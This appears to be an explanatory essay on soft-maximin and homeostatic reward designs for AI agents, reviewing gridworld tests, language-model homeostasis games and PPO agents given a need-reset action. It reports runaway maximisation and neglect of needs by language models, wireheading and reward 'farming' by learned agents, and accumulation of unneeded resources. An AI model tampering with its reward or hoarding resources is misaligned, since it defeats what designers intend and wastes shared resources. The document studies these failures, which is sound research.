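A maximin rule, such as Leontief utility, ranks options only by their lowest score. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, wanted a rule that gives priority to the worst objective without ignoring the others. The most successful of their rules, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), converts the score x on each objective into

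f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

and then adds up the results. They compared it with an earlier rule called MORE (multi-objective reward exponential), which uses −e^(−x) for all scores. Apart from a constant, this is the CARA function with α = 1, applied to each objective separately. With two objectives, MORE ranks outcomes in the same order as −ln(e^(−x) + e^(−y)), which is very close to the smaller of x and y when they are far apart.

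The next table shows how much a small improvement is worth, per unit, to an agent whose three objectives stand at −3, 3 and 10. The values are the slopes of the formulas.

| Rule | Objective at −3 | Objective at 3 | Objective at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFELLA | 20.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| MORE | 20.1 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SFELLA and MORE both give most of their weight to the objective that is doing badly. Once a need is well supplied, further gains soon add almost nothing to MORE's score, because it has an upper limit, but they keep adding a little to SFELLA's, which has no limit.

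Both rules depend on the units of measurement. Counting memory in megabytes instead of gigabytes multiplies the score by a thousand and changes how the agent trades memory against everything else. The formula min(c/2, m/3) avoids this problem because it divides each input by the amount one job needs.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA on four tasks that an agent can complete with or without causing damage. In Doors, the agent can walk straight through two doors to reach its goal, but it should close them behind it. In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of its path, and the quickest way leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the two Bottles tasks, it delivers bottles and may drop some. The agent receives one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding side effects. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it did overall.

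Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a linear sum of the two rewards and with a threshold rule, under which the agent first brings the side-effects reward up to a fixed level and only then pursues the task. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives average hidden scores after training.

| Task | Linear sum | Threshold rule | SFELLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
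| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 | 4.4 |

SFELLA matched the threshold rule on three tasks and learned them faster. On breakable bottles, its average score during training was 6.5, against 1.8 for the threshold rule. But it did badly on Sokoban, where an agent that pushes the box into the corner scores −4. SFELLA's average suggests that it usually did this. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effects reward by ten, SFELLA reached 40 as well, so its failure was at least partly due to how that reward was scaled.

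Their experiments with food and drink have more to do with hoarding. The agent moves between a food tile, a drink tile and a gap between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food but uses 0.09 drink, and each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink but uses 0.018 food. The combined total therefore grows fastest if the agent stays on the food tile forever, gaining 100 food and losing 90 drink every 1,000 steps. The linear agent did settle on collecting one resource. SFELLA and MORE spent about 11 per cent of their time on food and 56 to 57 per cent on drink, which kept both needs supplied.

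Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. Visiting it uses up food and drink, but nothing uses up the gold. When each step on the tile gave 0.1 gold, both agents spent only about 4 of the last 5,000 steps there. When each step gave 1.6 gold, SFELLA spent about 258 steps there, while the MORE agent spent only 40. SFELLA collected more than 80 units of gold per 1,000 steps and let its food and drink run down by about 2.

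MORE's visits to the gold tile peaked when a step yielded between 0.2 and 0.4 gold, and fell when the yield was higher. Its utility has an upper limit, so it needed fewer visits when each one yielded more. Smith and colleagues prefer SFELLA's behaviour because they want an agent that still responds to large opportunities. However, MORE's behaviour is better for limiting accumulation. Both agents balance their needs, but SFELLA also keeps accumulating gold that its other needs don't require.

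Smith and colleagues point out another problem, which gets worse as the number of objectives grows. If every possible action harms at least one objective, an agent that protects its worst score may do nothing. In the bottles task, an agent using the threshold rule could pick up two bottles and then neither put one down nor carry them to the destination. They suggest that an agent should ask a person for help when its rule rejects an action that a linear sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan.

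These worlds have only a few tiles, and the agents learn by simple methods designed for small problems. The results show what the formulas reward, but they provide little evidence about whether a large modern system would learn the same restraint. Pihlakas's later work addresses that question by testing whether language models follow rewards of this kind.

### Language models with more than one need

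Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple text-based games. At each of 100 steps, the model received the current state, its latest rewards and the full history of the game, and replied with how much it would consume or harvest. Each model played ten episodes.

In the simplest homeostasis game, a single level drifts by a random amount between −5 and 3 at each step, so it falls by 1 on average. The model can raise the level but not lower it. It earns one point per unit consumed, but whenever the level is more than 10 away from its target, it loses ten points for each unit of distance. Under these rules, a model that raised the level to 50 above the target would earn 50 points and then lose about 12,000 while waiting for the level to drift back. Another version has two such levels, which don't affect each other.

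In the harvesting game, two stocks start at 110 and 120, and the model can add a total of 10 units per step. Returns to each stock are logarithmic, and the model loses points if the stocks become unequal. Dividing the units so that both stocks end at 615 earns about 337 points. Putting everything into the smaller stock earns about 232 and incurs penalties of more than 24,000. (These totals also follow from the formulas.)

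In the last game, a renewable resource can grow to 20 units. A model can take 5 units per step from a full stock forever. If it takes everything each time, only 1 unit grows back.

The rewards therefore give the models no reason to over-collect. Even so, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, an online account of the study, report that both models often did:

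- With one homeostatic need, both models largely succeeded.
- With two, both repeatedly drove one need far above its target, and one model consumed more at every step. Sometimes a model neglected a need altogether.
- In the harvesting game, both often put everything into one stock and ignored the other. They did much better when the instructions mentioned the need for balance, though they still failed occasionally.
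- With the renewable resource, one model took too little and the other took enough to slow regrowth, though not enough to exhaust the supply.

Failures often came after a long period of sensible play, and a model that had started to fail usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply confused, because their failures so often involved maximising one thing without limit. They suspect that language models have an underlying bias towards single, unbounded goals.

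A simpler explanation, which they also consider, is that the models repeat their own earlier choices. A language model continues patterns in text, and after 50 steps most of its input is a list of its own past choices. If it has raised its consumption a few times, it may keep raising it to continue the pattern. The games can be played well without the history, so running them without it would help distinguish the two explanations. The models' success with a single need is also evidence against a general appetite for more, since a model with such an appetite should have overconsumed there too.

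Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are small models from 2024, and newer models are far better at long tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failure patterns by reading the logs themselves, so what counts as runaway behaviour depends partly on their judgement. The models collect points in a game and have no chance to take money, computing power or permissions, so their behaviour is at best indirect evidence about how an agent would treat real resources.

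Pihlakas and colleagues plan a game called "complementary goods" that would test perfect complements directly. Their example is left and right shoes. The game would test over-collection more cleanly than the harvesting game, where a model that neglects one stock can still earn something from each unit it adds to the other. Collecting only left shoes couldn't be a reasonable response to diminishing returns. They also describe *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, a companion set of eight gridworld environments that test for the same mistakes, and for agents that ignore safety constraints or use up shared resources. Preliminary comparisons hint that standard reinforcement-learning agents have some of the same weaknesses as language models.

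### An agent that can reset its own needs

Even a well-designed homeostatic reward is useful only if the agent learns the behaviour it favours. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in DoorKey, a game where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent learned through PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected.

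The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and usually grows a little at every step. The agent's "drive" is the sum of the squares of the three needs,

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent's satiation reward is the amount by which its drive has fallen. It also receives a task reward of nearly 1 if it reaches the goal quickly.

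This makes it impossible to earn unlimited satiation reward. If the agent lets a need grow from 0 to 0.1, its drive rises by 0.01 and it loses 0.01 of reward. When it relieves that need, it gets the same 0.01 back. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate values cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Because D_T can't be negative, the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds if the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ of at most 1. The discounted total is

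D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2) D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1) D_T

and everything subtracted from D₀ is at least zero.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that sets all three needs to zero. An agent that uses it is wireheading, which means tampering with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. The proof still applies, because a reset only changes the value of the drive. An agent that keeps resetting and never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75.

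The best policy tampers a little but also solves the task, because solving it earns more. Metoyer worked out good routes for 200 layouts of the game. With the reset action available, an agent that reset its needs once or twice and then went to the goal earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

The trained agents nearly always failed to do so. Metoyer ran 20 training runs in each of four settings. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO rescaled its learning signal within each batch of experience (a common step called advantage normalisation). Each setting used the same random seeds with and without the reset action.

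| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All settings | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In another game, KeyCorridor, no run out of 20 succeeded with the reset action, and all 20 succeeded without it.

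With normalisation on and needs growing at the slower rate, agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiation reward raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well cut it to 1.

### Why the agents failed to learn

The failed agents did badly even by the reward they were trained on. In replays, they earned between 0.69 and 0.72, less than half of what the best routes earned. An agent that maximised this reward would have gone to the goal, so the failure came from the learning process, which didn't find the optimum.

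These agents' choices were close to random overall, and they had not learned to press reset constantly. They pressed it on between 6 and 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. They usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random for 640 steps presses reset about 91 times. That is probably enough to keep its needs low and earn most of the available 0.75, so it has little left to learn from the satiation reward except when to press. It rarely reaches the goal, and the frequent small rewards from pressing may obscure the occasional large one. The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 runs with the reset action reached the goal at some point, typically early in training. Of the 77 that reached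 it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before they got worse.

The evidence comes from two simple games and, apart from normalisation, almost entirely from one configuration of PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep exploring. That setting could matter a lot, because the failed agents behave almost at random. A different value might let the agent learn the task despite the reset action.

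Some agents also failed when they couldn't reset anything. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key because each pick-up relieved a need, a behaviour Metoyer calls farming. With normalisation on, none of the 20 agents farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when needs grew by 1/30. When needs grew even faster, agents that farmed ended up with negative satiation rewards, because they kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs stayed close to their maximum.

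Like the language models that drove one need far above target and neglected the other, these agents over-served one need although the reward favoured balance. But the cause may be different, and the farming didn't generalise well. It disappeared in DoorKey when Metoyer turned normalisation off, and in KeyCorridor agents repeated pick-ups early in training but nearly all of them stopped.

### Putting a price on the reset

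Metoyer also tried charging the agent for each press, in the setting with slower growth and normalisation on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical episode length, in steps | Share of steps spent pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 0.0% |

An ideal agent gains little from the reset action. In a simplified version of DoorKey, Metoyer calculated that being able to press it without penalty was worth only 0.012, and that the best policy would stop using it once the penalty per press exceeded about 0.0114. With a penalty of 0.01, the best policy presses once and then goes to the goal. The trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of about 0.27, and most never learned the task.

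With a penalty of 0.1, every run solved the task, although learning was slower than without the reset action, and 7 of the 20 agents still pressed reset at least once per episode on average. Metoyer had expected only 3 of the 20 runs to succeed at that penalty. Penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 have not been tested, so learning could recover anywhere in that range.

A designer who wants to discourage an agent from acquiring useless resources therefore can't rely on the calculation for an ideal agent, which stops collecting spare processors if doing so lowers its reward at all. A learner may keep collecting them despite a small loss of reward, because it hasn't learned that it would do better without them.
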